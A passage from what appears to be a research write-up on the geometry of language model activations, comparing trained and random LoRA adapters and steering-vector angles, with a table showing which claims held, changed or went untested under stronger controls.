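Gröger and colleagues found that, on 17 tasks, a trained LoRA changed different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91 between each input's change and the mean change. In their control, a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84, so the 0.91 is only weak evidence of an effect of training. Activations have a large component in common, so almost any fixed matrix will move them in similar directions. Training made a much larger difference when they compared the LoRA's mean change with a separately trained shift adapter. The cosine was 0.64 for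 the trained LoRA and 0.06 for the random one.

A region usually measures narrower toward another behavior's vector than toward a random direction. In 205 of 213 runs, a trait lost half its gain at a smaller angle when turned toward another trait. The typical angle of 44° for random directions is therefore a poor guide to a region's width in the directions that most affect the model.

The strongest control in the table isn't right for every test. The segment test, for example, needs a random vector at the same angle as the second adapter instead. A control that resembles what it imitates in one test may not resemble it in another, as happened with the imitations that Giglemiani and colleagues built.

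### The main claims

In the table, "held" means researchers tested a change and the claim survived, and "changed" means the result differed. A claim that held against the control named in the table can still fail against a stronger one.

| Claim | Layer | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations lie on plateaus with sharp borders | Held, but smoother when fewer layers follow | Held | Held against matched covariance |
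| Norm growth separates natural from synthetic activations | Changed: near chance at the end of some models | Changed: speed through one layer shows no difference | Held against matched covariance |
| Unrelated texts lie in separate basins | Untested beyond one block of layers per model | Untested | Held against matched covariance |
| Mixtures break a plateau later than contrastive directions do | Held | Held | Held against random differences |
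| The line between two trained adapters keeps the behavior | Untested for single layers | Held for languages, under two scores | Untested against a random vector at the same angle |
| A trait vector can turn 44° before it loses half its gain | Untested | Untested with two scores for one trait | Changed: 26° toward another trait |
| Classes form roughly convex regions | Changed: more convex toward the output | Changed: the two scores disagree for text | Held against random labels, a weak control |
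| Sets of trained states grow more alike with capability | Untested | Changed: no rise under CKA | Held against a full shuffle, untested within groups |
| The output changes smoothly around the weekday ring | Changed: in steps at layer 2 | Untested | Untested against paths between unrelated activations |
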